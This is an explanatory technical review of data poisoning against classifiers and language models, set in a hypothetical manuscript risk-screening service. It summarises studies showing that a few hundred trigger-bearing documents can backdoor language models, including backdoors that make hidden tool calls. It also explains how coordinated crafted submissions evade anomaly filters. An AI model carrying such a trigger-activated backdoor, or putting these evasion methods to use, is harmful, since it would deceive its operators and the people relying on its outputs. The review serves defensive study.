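Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family, according to AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many of the samples had been submitted to VirusTotal within a short time. Their code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time, which records when a program was built. The researchers concluded that someone had used a code-rewriting tool to turn an original file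 into many variants.

According to MITRE, several antivirus companies began to classify the variants as part of the ransomware family, although most of the variants would not run. MITRE says the files poisoned the data that the companies' models use to identify the family.

There is little evidence for that last step. The published account includes no count of the files, no comparison of a model before and after, and no example of a harmless program that a scanner blocked as a result. Labelling a broken copy of ransomware as ransomware is also defensible. The case is better evidence about how files get labelled than about any resulting damage. Several companies gave the same label to files that probably came from one source, so an operator who treated their agreement as independent confirmation would have been wrong.

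### When a fixed number is enough

The results so far give the amount of poison as a percentage of the training set. A larger training set is not necessarily safer against backdoors, even though an attacker must submit more documents to reach the same percentage.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested poisoning on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). In the standard setting, they used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

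The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. Each began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

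The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required the same share of the training text at every model size, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, which they tested at poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%. They found it again in fine-tuning, when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

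The SpamBayes formula, although it describes a far simpler system, suggests one reason why an attacker may not need more poisoned documents when the training set is larger. Suppose that a trigger word appears in no honest document and that an attacker gets 21 high-risk documents containing it into the training set. The word's raw score is 1 because no low-risk document contains it, and its smoothed score is 0.98. Both scores are the same whether there are 5,000 honest documents in each class or 500,000.

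More clean data makes poisoning harder only to the extent that it contains evidence against the false association. Suppose a word appears in 0.4% of low-risk documents and, before the attack, in no high-risk ones. With 5,000 documents in each class, the attacker needs 21 crafted documents to push the word's raw score above 0.5. With 500,000 in each class, the attacker needs 2,009, because the number of honest low-risk documents containing the word has grown from 20 to 2,000. Extra clean data doesn't help against a phrase that only the attacker uses, because honest documents never contain it.

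The 250-document result does not carry over directly to an indiscriminate attack on a classifier. The backdoor in that result only had to affect text that contained its trigger, whereas an indiscriminate attack has to change the scores of documents that other people write. The words and subjects of those documents also appear in thousands of honest training examples.

Labels are another obstacle, because an outsider who sends manuscripts to the screening service chooses only the text, not its label. This obstacle was absent from the language-model tests. Language models initially learn by predicting the next piece of text, so they could learn to produce gibberish after the trigger without anyone labelling it. In the fine-tuning tests, the attacker chose both the request and the answer, and the answer served as the label.

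The result applies more directly if the service fine-tunes a language model on past manuscripts and the attacker wants a phrase that lowers a later manuscript's score. A few hundred harmless manuscripts containing the phrase might then be enough, however many honest ones the service had collected. But the figure 250 is specific to the gibberish backdoor, and the backdoor that researchers tried on a hate-speech dataset often failed even when a large share of the data was poisoned.

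*SilentCall* (2026), a follow-up, found a much higher minimum. It fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to make hidden tool calls (requests to outside software) when a trigger was present. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even though 750 made up as much as 49% of the data. It became common from about 1,000. As in the earlier study, success was predicted by the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The evidence on this point is weaker, however, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples.

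The same experiments showed that clean data helps the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. If the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the model made the hidden calls too readily, and a defender could catch it without knowing the trigger. The attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to plant the backdoor, but no more than there are clean ones.

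A backdoor may not show up in ordinary tests. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned 0.1% of the data in the first stage of training, then put the models through the later stages that developers use to shape behaviour. The finished models never produced the planted command on ordinary prompts in the main test, and they kept their full capability.

For ordinary documents without a trigger, an attack's success may depend on the share of training examples that are poisoned. The Lethal Dose Conjecture, which Wang, Levine and Feizi put forward in 2022, concerns targeted attacks that add, delete or change training examples. It proposes that the number of poisoned examples a system can tolerate grows in proportion to N/n, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of clean examples that the most efficient possible learner would need to classify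 the target document correctly. Doubling the training set would then double the tolerable number, and a document that is hard to learn, with a large n, would be easier to attack. An operator cannot simply calculate this limit, because n is usually unknown.

### How far apart the classes are

The same share of poisoned training data can damage one classifier far more than another. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, looked for the reason in the data. They ran the strongest known attacks on linear classifiers, which score a document with a weighted sum of its features. The attacker could add examples equal to 3% of the clean training set, choose their labels, and see the training data and the learning method. These conditions favour the attacker, so the results are closer to a worst case than to what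 an outsider could achieve.

| Dataset | Error before attack | Increase in error (percentage points) | Gap ÷ spread | Gap ÷ reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs or fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam or legitimate email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

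The last two columns give the explanation Suya and colleagues propose. The gap is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and the spread is the standard deviation of scores within a class. The reach is the difference between the highest and lowest weighted sums that any permitted document could have. If the gap is large relative to the spread, the classes hardly overlap, and if it is large relative to the reach, no single document can lie very far outside the normal range.

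The importance of the gap follows from a simple case that the researchers analyse exactly. Each class has scores in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the two averages are a distance g apart, and the best boundary lies halfway between them. If poisoning moves the boundary by s, the error becomes:

error = ½Φ(−(g/2 − s)/σ) + ½Φ(−(g/2 + s)/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the attack moves the boundary by one standard deviation. If the two classes' average scores are six standard deviations apart, the error rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If they are only two apart, it rises from 16% to 26%, because many more documents lie near the boundary when the classes overlap. An attacker with enough reach can reverse the rule, so that it labels high scores low-risk and low scores high-risk. The formula then no longer applies.

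For real data with many dimensions, Suya and colleagues prove an upper limit instead:

error after poisoning ≤ L + ε·ℓ(reach)

The error cannot exceed L + ε × ℓ(reach), where L is the average penalty on clean data before the attack, ε is the number of poisoned documents divided by the number of clean ones, and ℓ(reach) is the largest penalty that one permitted document can cause. With the hinge loss, a common choice, that penalty is 1 plus the reach. If L is 0.05, ε is 0.03 and the reach is 4, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 5, or 20%. If the reach is 40, the limit is 128%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100% anyway. Since ε and the largest penalty are multiplied, halving that penalty lowers the limit as much as halving the number of poisoned documents.

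The most vulnerable dataset was email from Enron, whose mail also formed the core of the SpamBayes experiments. The gap between its classes was only about 1% of its reach. This supports the idea that SpamBayes's collapse at 1% poisoning reflects the weaknesses of word-count spam filtering as much as the effects of poisoning in general. A risk-assessment system with better separated classes might tolerate a larger share of poisoned data.

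An operator cannot judge a classifier's vulnerability to poisoning from its accuracy. The census classifier was wrong more than a fifth of the time, yet the attack raised its error by only 3.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed the 3% of Enron examples closest to the boundary, the error before the attack fell to 0.2%, but the attack still added 33.1 points. The operator has to measure the gap, spread and reach directly, using clean data. These measures do not predict the exact damage. Suya and colleagues found a correlation across seven datasets but do not claim to have proved a cause.

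Defenders could change the system to improve either quantity. When the researchers reduced the reach by removing extreme examples from the Enron data before training, the error after the attack was 28.8% instead of 34.8%, still nearly ten times the error without an attack. Representing the inputs better helped more in a separate test on photos of trucks and ships. Networks that had trained for longer on clean images produced features that separated the two classes more clearly, and poisoning then did less harm.

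Embeddings play the same role for text, so the screening service could use an embedding model that has never been trained on submissions. How well this would work depends on how well the embeddings separate risky manuscripts from harmless ones. That may be hard if both discuss the same organisms and methods, as dual-use papers often do.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker has very different amounts of knowledge. The attacks on linear classifiers used the complete training data. The backdoor in language models required only a way to get documents into the training text, and no information about the model. The two attacks on SpamBayes needed little more than that.

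Attackers need the most knowledge when they must evade the system before they can poison it. In the fraud simulation, a single flagged transfer put the customer's account on hold, so a poor guess about the detector ended the attack on that customer. Such an attacker depends on the substitute detector being similar to the real one.

Dolejš and colleagues found that malware crafted to fool one model may not fool another. Files altered to fool MalConv, a neural network for detecting malware, evaded the attacker's substitute for the real detector only 0.3% of the time, because the two models represented files differently. Files altered by trial and error against the substitute itself evaded it up to 50.8% of the time. The researchers assumed that the real detector used similar features to the substitute and did not test one that used very different features.

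Keeping the detector secret helps less than the bank's detection rates might suggest. Paladini and colleagues say their weakest attacker has no knowledge of the detector, but this attacker still has real transfers from a bank to train a substitute on, and some of each victim's past payments. The researchers admit that the bank transfers would be hard to obtain. Attackers who had them could steal large sums without knowing the bank's algorithm, features or retraining schedule. An operator should therefore protect the training data as carefully as the model, and avoid publishing exact scores that would let outsiders test drafts. For manuscripts, the data may be impossible to protect, since many harmless and dual-use papers are already public.

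### When the system retrains, and on what

The retraining schedule limits how quickly an attack can build up. In the fraud simulation, the attacker waits for the bank to retrain after each round before trying larger amounts. Over two months, the attacker gets about eight rounds if the bank retrains weekly and four if it retrains fortnightly. However, a detector that is retrained less often takes longer to learn about new kinds of fraud.

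An operator can retrain often but leave out the newest documents. A delay of a few weeks gives customers time to dispute payments and staff time to correct labels. The delay would not help against documents with correct labels, such as the emails in the SpamBayes attacks, unless someone looked for them during that time.

Clean documents that arrive later dilute the poison slowly. In the earlier example, 101 crafted manuscripts raised the score of a rare word from 0 to 0.83. Suppose that the service then receives only honest manuscripts, in the same proportions as before, and keeps every document. The word's score falls to 0.71 when the number of honest documents has doubled, to 0.50 when it has grown fivefold to 50,000, and to 0.34 when it has grown tenfold. A trigger that no honest author uses would keep its score of nearly 1 indefinitely.

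If a system continues training an existing model instead of starting again from all its stored documents, later clean training can gradually overwrite what the model learned from the poison. Souly and colleagues trained models with the language-switching backdoor on clean text for at least 1,700 further steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, but they had only three cases to compare and declined to draw a rule.

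They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. An operator who fine-tunes a model as the last step before use has less reason to expect a backdoor to fade, because no clean training follows.

The attack also needed more poisoned examples when Souly and colleagues packed many of them into the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes in one step. They suspect that a model has to train on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps for the attack to work. A burst of crafted documents would then be less effective if the system processed them together, but most training programs shuffle their data, which would spread the documents out again.

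Some systems give recent documents more weight or discard old ones. In these systems, poisoned documents have more influence when they first arrive and lose influence as they age, but an attacker can keep submitting new ones to replace them. In their malware study, Dolejš and colleagues cover only one round of poisoning and leave repeated rounds to future work.

| Condition | Evidence | What a defender can change |
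|---|---|---|
| The label serves the attacker's aim | Dolejš and colleagues: malware recall fell from 94.7% to 86.0% with wrong labels and was reportedly stable with correct ones | Confirm low-risk verdicts before training on them; set the threshold on a trusted set |
| There are enough crafted documents | Souly and colleagues: 250 documents planted a backdoor at every model size, and 100 did not | Count documents as well as shares; look for rare phrases that recur |
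| The classes overlap | Suya and colleagues: the same attack budget added about 2 points of error on some datasets and 33 on others | Use features learned from data that outsiders cannot alter |
| One document can have a large effect | Suya and colleagues: removing extreme emails cut the error after an attack from 34.8% to 28.8% | Limit document length and extreme values |
| The attacker can predict the system's verdicts | Paladini and colleagues: attacks with full knowledge went unnoticed, while the bank detected 55% to 91% of the others | Protect training data and exact scores |
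| The system retrains before anyone corrects the data | Paladini and colleagues: missed frauds entered training as legitimate payments | Delay training on new documents; keep earlier versions of the model |

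## How anomaly scoring filters submissions

Crafted documents often look different from legitimate ones because they have to change what a classifier learns. The emails in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for instance, were hundreds of times as long as ordinary email. An anomaly filter uses such differences to find crafted documents without knowing the attack in advance. It gives each document an anomaly score, which measures how much the document differs from the rest of the data, and removes or holds back any that score above a threshold.

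### From document to decision

*Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2021) describes how to filter a classifier's training data by anomaly score. The screening service would do this before each retraining. It would convert every manuscript into a list of numbers, such as word counts or an embedding, and use these to calculate a description of normal data, such as the average position of each class. It would then score each manuscript by how far it departs from that description, and remove a chosen share of each class, taking those with the highest scores. If that share were 5%, the service would leave out 250 of its 5,000 high-risk manuscripts and 250 of its 5,000 low-risk ones, and train on the other 9,500.

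The filter determines only which manuscripts the classifier trains on. A manuscript left out of training still needs a risk score, and an unusual manuscript isn't necessarily risky.

In the version Koh and colleagues study, the filter calculates its description of normal data from the whole training set, including any poisoned documents. Crafted documents can therefore shift the standard the filter applies to them. A service with a set of trusted documents could calculate the description from those instead.

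### Five anomaly scores

Koh and colleagues define five scores. In the formulas, x is a document's list of numbers, y is its label, and μ_y is the centre of its class, meaning the average of all the lists with that label. The bars ‖ ‖ give the length of a list, so ‖x − μ_y‖ is the straight-line distance between x and μ_y. That distance to the class centre is the simplest score:

‖x − μ_y‖

A manuscript labelled high-risk gets a high anomaly score if it lies far from the average high-risk manuscript. Distance in every direction counts equally, including directions unrelated to risk.

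The "slab" score counts only the direction that runs from one class centre to the other:

|(μ_high − μ_low) · (x − μ_y)|

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. This gives the document's distance from its class centre along the line between the centres, multiplied by the length of that line. The length is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

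The training-loss score measures how badly a classifier fits a document after training on everything, without any filtering:

ℓ(y, f(x))

Here f is that classifier and ℓ is the penalty used in training. One common penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the document's label. If a manuscript is labelled low-risk and the classifier gives that label a probability of 90%, the manuscript scores 0.1. If the probability is 10%, it scores 2.3. The score works best for detecting wrong labels, so it would probably have missed the attack emails against SpamBayes, which were correctly labelled.

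The SVD score takes its name from singular value decomposition, a method for finding the main directions of variation in a dataset:

‖x − VVᵀx‖

The columns of V are the k main directions, and VVᵀx is the closest approximation to x that can be built from them. The score is the size of the remainder, x − VVᵀx, so a document scores high when its features combine in a way that few others share. Koh and colleagues kept just enough directions to bring the sum of squared remainders across the dataset below 5% of the data's total sum of squares.

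The last score is the distance from x to its k-th nearest document. Koh and colleagues set k to 5, so a document with five close neighbours gets a low score even if the group is far from all other documents.

### An example with ten documents

Suppose the service has only ten documents and represents each with two numbers. Four low-risk documents lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so their centre is (0, 0). The six high-risk documents in the table are centred at (10, 0). The table gives slab scores divided by 10, the distance between the two centres. The SVD score keeps one main direction, which is almost exactly horizontal. The last column uses k = 1 because there are so few documents.

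| High-risk document | Distance to centre | Slab | SVD | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 6) | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| B (6, 0) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| C (10, −2) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| D (11, −1) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| E (11, −2) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| F (12, −1) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A filter that removes the most anomalous document would remove A if it used the distance to the centre, but B if it used the slab score. A has the lowest possible slab score.

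Removing either A or B could be a mistake. B lies between the two classes and, if crafted, would pull the boundary towards the low-risk documents. A lies off to one side, in a direction so far unrelated to risk. It could be the first manuscript about a new kind of hazard, or a crafted one meant to make a harmless subject look risky. The scores measure only position, so they can't be used to distinguish these two cases.

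### Isolation forests and spectral signatures

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a document from the rest. The computer picks one of the numbers in the embedding at random, cuts the data at a random value, and repeats this within each part until every document is alone. These cuts form a tree. Xiao and Fan (2025) explain in *Text-ADBench* that anomalies need fewer cuts on average over many trees. In the example, B always needs at least two cuts, but a single random cut on the vertical axis would isolate A five times out of eight, because no other document lies between heights 1 and 6.

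Spectral signatures use a network that has already trained on the suspect data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take the list of numbers r by which the network internally represents each example, and score it within its class:

((r − r̄) · v)²

Here r̄ is the class average and v is the direction in which the class varies most. This score is nearly the reverse of the SVD score, which ignores variation along the main directions. The reasoning is that a backdoor trigger predicts the label by itself, so training amplifies it until it becomes a main direction.

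The method worked well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With 250 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000, the network misclassified about 90% of images that carried the trigger. Filtering and retraining brought that rate to within one percentage point of a clean network's. The same score failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to the raw images.

The method can provably separate poisoned from clean examples if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group and ε is the poisoned share of the class. For this guarantee to apply, the averages must be about 8σ apart when 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 24σ apart when 1% is. The method may work with smaller distances, but the proof offers little assurance against attacks that poison only a small share of the class.

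### Scores for wording and repetition

Perplexity, the measure of unpredictability that Souly and colleagues used to test their gibberish backdoor, can also serve as an anomaly score. For a text of T words or word fragments it is:

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(w_t | w_1 … w_{t−1}))

The term p is the probability a language model gives each word after reading the ones before it. If that probability is typically 1 in 40, the text's perplexity is 40. Gibberish and stray trigger words raise perplexity. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also compares the perplexity of two parts of the same text, because a large difference between them can indicate poisoning.

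Near-duplicate detection looks for documents that are too similar. A common measure divides the number of short word sequences that two documents share by the number that appear in either. MinHash estimates this figure without comparing every pair of documents in full.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Anti-AI in the Wild* how much the result depends on how the text is produced. They studied websites that feed generated pages to AI companies' crawlers, some to waste the crawlers' time and some to poison training data. One site reused a small pool of pages, and its 179 captures in a public web archive contained 55 distinct documents. Two others generated fresh text, and their 525 captures contained 509.

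### The 2017 guarantee

Tests against known attacks leave open whether a better attack exists. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to settle this by calculating a limit that no indiscriminate attack could exceed. For a linear classifier f, the approximate limit on the average penalty after poisoning is the smallest value, over all possible f, of:

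L(f) + ε · (largest ℓ(y, f(x)) that the filter permits)

L(f) is the average penalty on clean data and ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean documents, as in the limit that Suya and colleagues used. The filter excludes extreme documents, which reduces the largest penalty and so lowers the limit.

Steinhardt and colleagues combined the slab score with the distance to the class centre. They first assumed that the filter had the true centres, so that poison couldn't move them. Under that assumption, they could guarantee an error of at most 7% on handwritten 1s and 7s, even when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The guaranteed limit was 10% on photos of dogs and fish. None of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4% on either set of images.

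The filter failed on text. Crafted reviews equal to 3% of the clean data all passed it and raised the error on IMDB film reviews from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to the classification, which gave an attacker many ways to craft reviews that the filter would accept. The Enron emails were also much easier to attack than the images.

A more realistic filter has to estimate the centres from poisoned data. The image sets were still safe when the poison amounted to 5% or less of the clean data. At 30%, the error reached 40% on the digits and 22% on the photos, because the crafted examples had shifted the estimated centres.

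The calculation also requires the clean data, which an operator under attack doesn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to compare defences at the design stage. It doesn't cover targeted attacks or backdoors, and it assumes that the honest documents the filter removes have little effect on the classifier. That assumption is awkward for a system meant partly to recognise new risks.

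### What filters catch in text

Anomaly filters are good at finding crude attacks. Koh and colleagues report that common filters defeated every earlier attack they tested, none of which was designed to avoid detection. The filters missed the new attacks that Koh and colleagues designed to evade them. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of backdoors in language models, an off-the-shelf quality classifier flagged every poisoned text, but the researchers had not tried to make those texts look natural.

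*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well anomaly scores find unusual text in general. It tested every pairing of eight embedding models with eight detectors, including isolation forests and nearest-neighbour distance, on six datasets in which about 3% of the texts were anomalies. The best combination reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 for email spam, but only 0.64 for hate speech and 0.56 for offensive posts, the last barely better than guessing. Spam formed compact groups in the embeddings, while hateful posts were scattered among ordinary ones. Even these figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because an operator without labelled examples of the attack cannot know which of the 64 combinations is best.

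More complicated detectors may not help. Xiao and Fan found that deep-learning methods had no advantage over simple ones, such as nearest-neighbour distance, when both used embeddings from large language models.

Anomaly detectors performed poorly in a direct test on poisoned text. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 honest mathematics questions and answers. The poison made a fine-tuned model reveal other contributors' questions. They tried three anomaly detectors designed for text and set each to flag 2% of the examples, roughly the true poisoned share. The best version caught 39% of the poisoned examples but also flagged about 65 honest ones, so 37% of what it flagged was poisoned. Most other versions caught none. A language model that judged the quality of each example caught 4%.

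These examples were hard to find because they were well-written questions on the right subject. The researchers had also removed duplicate texts before scoring, so the detectors could not use repetition as evidence. An attack on risk scores might be easier to detect, but an operator can't rely on that.

Poisoned text can have lower perplexity than honest text. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), poisoned answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for honest ones. Zhang and colleagues found a median of 31 for text from Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty training data, and 42 for ordinary web text. Fluent generated text is predictable, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would remove honest writing first. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned examples also removed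 18% of the clean ones.

The training-loss score failed in the same direction in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026). Its area under the ROC curve was 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on two others, so poisoned examples almost always had lower loss than clean ones. A filter for unusually low loss would have separated the two almost perfectly. But the operator would have had to know beforehand to look for low loss, and mislabelled documents typically have high loss.

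### Setting the threshold without knowing the poisoned share

Furukawa and Oprea could match the threshold to the poisoned share because they had added the poison themselves. An operator has to choose a threshold without knowing that share, and the existing methods for choosing one rely on different assumptions.

The simplest approach is to remove a fixed share of documents, as Koh and colleagues do. The service would leave out 5% of its documents every time, even if all of them were legitimate. Tran and colleagues instead assume a maximum number of poisoned examples and remove one and a half times as many. If the service assumed at most 100 in a class of 5,000, it would remove 150, including at least 50 legitimate documents if the assumption were correct. If there were actually 200 crafted documents, at least 50 would remain.

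Some methods set the cutoff at a natural break in the scores. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, sort the training examples by the probability the classifier assigns to their labels and cut the list at the steepest jump. This doesn't require an estimate of the share of examples that are poisoned, but the list always has a steepest jump, even when there has been no attack.

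*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each example by how widely the change it would make to a language model spreads across different directions. It sets the threshold in the valley between two peaks in the distribution of scores, or uses a fixed threshold of 0.7 when there is no clear valley. *TraceGuard* (2026), which filters pairs of images and text, also adapts the amount it removes to the data, but lists false positives on entirely clean data as a remaining limitation.

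The operator can also set the threshold using documents known to be clean. *Cordyceps* (2026) scored 500 clean examples and used the 95th percentile as the threshold, so that about 5% of clean examples would exceed it. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a defence for text summarisers, also uses clean data to set the threshold for its check on factual errors.

Setting the threshold at a percentile of the trusted set's scores is probably the best choice for the screening service, because it requires no guess about the attacker. The number of flagged documents can then vary. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, about 50 of 1,000 honest manuscripts received in a month should exceed it. A count of 90 would be very unlikely by chance and would justify a closer look, though a new research topic could also explain it. The trusted set has to be large enough for the chosen percentile. With 500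 documents, the 95th percentile depends on the 25 highest scores, but a false-positive rate of 0.1% would correspond to half a document, so the set is too small for that rate.

Whatever the method, most flagged documents will be honest when crafted ones are rare. Suppose a filter catches 80% of crafted documents and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. With 101 crafted documents among 10,000 honest ones, it flags about 81 crafted and 500 honest documents, so 14% of its flags are correct. With only 10 crafted documents, fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

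### Rare but honest submissions

A film-review classifier can lose 500 unusual reviews without much harm, but unusual documents may be the most valuable ones for a risk-assessment system. The first truthful report of a new hazard has unfamiliar terms, few neighbours and a high perplexity, and a classifier trained on older cases may predict a different label for it. The report would therefore look suspicious on almost every score in this section.

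If the service discards such documents automatically, the gap in its knowledge can maintain itself. With k = 5, a manuscript on a new subject stops looking isolated once five similar ones are in the dataset. But if the service throws out each manuscript as it arrives, the sixth looks just as strange as the first. (An attacker can meet the same condition by sending crafted documents in groups.)

Standard tests can easily miss the harm done by removing honest examples. On a set of questions with 10% poison, the filter by Zhao and colleagues removed all 100 poisoned examples per 1,000, but also roughly 80 honest ones. A rival method that groups similar examples removed about twice as many honest ones. With the filter by Zhao and colleagues, the model's accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its accuracy without filtering. However, average accuracy on ordinary questions would hardly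 change even if all the examples of one rare kind disappeared.

Zhang and colleagues found that the steps used to clean FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models, kept 13% of the poisoned text from Poison Fountain but only 0.3% of real technical documentation. Most of the removals came from a rule requiring a large majority of words to contain a letter. This rule makes sense for web pages, but scientific manuscripts full of measurements and formulas could also fail it.

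### Discarding, down-weighting and holding

How a flagged document is handled affects honest and crafted submissions differently. Discarding it removes all its influence, including anything the classifier could have learned from it. Down-weighting keeps the document but multiplies its term in the training loss by a number below 1. With a weight of 0.1, ten flagged documents count as much as one unflagged document. Holding it for review keeps it out of training until a person decides whether to include it.

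The SpamBayes formula illustrates the difference. The table shows the smoothed scores of three words, assuming that the filter flags every new submission that contains one of them. The first is a rare word that appears in 20 low-risk documents and that an attacker adds to 101 high-risk ones. The second is the name of a new hazard in six genuine high-risk manuscripts. The third is a trigger in 250 harmless manuscripts labelled low-risk.

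| Treatment of flagged documents | Attacked rare word | Name of new hazard | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Give them a weight of 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Discard or hold them | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Down-weighting is a reasonable compromise for the first two words. It keeps the classifier from treating the rare word as evidence of risk, while still letting it learn something about the new hazard. It does almost nothing against the trigger, because no honest document contains that word and even 25 documents' worth of evidence is enough for the classifier to learn it.

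Discarding and holding a submission have the same effect at the next retraining, but the service can correct a mistake only if it held the submission. If a reviewer confirms the six manuscripts, the name of the hazard rises from 0.50 to 0.93 at the following retraining. Holding causes delay and takes staff time, and the backlog can grow quickly if the filter holds back as many honest documents as the malware filter that Dolejš and colleagues tested. Automatic discarding is therefore easiest to defend for faults that no honest submission would have, such as a file made up of random characters.

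The service can make it more useful to hold flagged manuscripts by keeping them together and comparing new submissions with them as well as with the training set. This would group independent reports of the same new hazard, but it would also group a batch of crafted submissions. An anomaly score doesn't measure who sent a manuscript or whether its claims are true, and a reviewer would need to know both to tell the two kinds of group apart.

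## How coordinated submissions pass an anomaly filter

An anomaly filter scores documents one at a time, but an outsider who submits a hundred can plan them as a group. Koh and colleagues used this weakness in attacks, first published in 2018, that got past all five filters they had defined: distance to the class centre, the slab score, training loss, the SVD score and distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. The filters had earlier worked against attacks that were not designed to evade them, but this was weak evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who tried to.

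### Five filters against three attacks

The researchers attacked linear classifiers trained on 4,137 Enron emails and 25,000 IMDB film reviews. The attacker could add documents equal to 3% of the clean training set (about 124 emails or 750 reviews) and choose their labels. Each filter then removed the most anomalous 5% of each class. That is about 213 documents in the email dataset, so a filter with a perfect anomaly score could have removed nearly all the poison.

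Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and judged each attack by the lowest error it caused against any of them, so each result below is for the filter that worked best against that attack.

| Attack | How it chooses documents | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.9% | 11.9% | |
| Influence | Adjusts them in small steps, each of which raises the error | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
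| KKT | Picks a faulty classifier, then solves for documents that produce it | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | Repeatedly adds the acceptable document that the current classifier fits worst | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

Older attacks did much less damage. An earlier form of the influence attack, whose documents were spread out, raised the Enron error to no more than 11% against the loss and SVD filters. An earlier form of the min-max attack raised it to 10% against the loss filter. The researchers describe these attacks as defeated, although 10% is still more than three times the normal error rate. They had strengthened both attacks for the comparison, so the original versions would have done less damage.

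The 2018 version of the paper describes what each filter contributed against the influence attack:

| Filter | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | Essential, because without it the attacker could use documents extreme enough to change the classifier without limit |
| Slab | Lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset |
| Training loss | Lowered the Enron error by a few points |
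| SVD | Very little |
| Nearest neighbours | Very little |

Running all five filters together would probably not have helped much, because the attacker designed the crafted emails to pass every one. It would also have discarded many honest emails, since all of the roughly 213 emails that a filter removes are honest when the crafted ones pass. If the five filters flagged different emails, together they could remove up to a quarter of the data.

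### Why a tight group looks normal

The nearest-neighbour score is the easiest to defeat. If an outsider sends the screening service six near-identical manuscripts, each has five close neighbours and scores almost zero, even if the group is far from everything else. The filter might well have caught one such manuscript if it had been sent alone.

Grouping crafted documents also weakens the SVD and loss filters. If enough of them differ from normal documents in the same way, that difference can become one of the main directions of variation, which the SVD score ignores. Fitting one strange document barely reduces a classifier's total loss, but fitting a hundred similar ones can reduce it considerably. Once the classifier fits them, each has a lower loss and the loss filter is less likely to flag it.

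Koh and colleagues prove that crowding the documents together need not weaken the attack against two common linear classifiers, the support vector machine and logistic regression. If an attacker can produce a classifier with a varied set of acceptable documents, they can produce the same one with copies of only two, one for each class, without increasing the total number.

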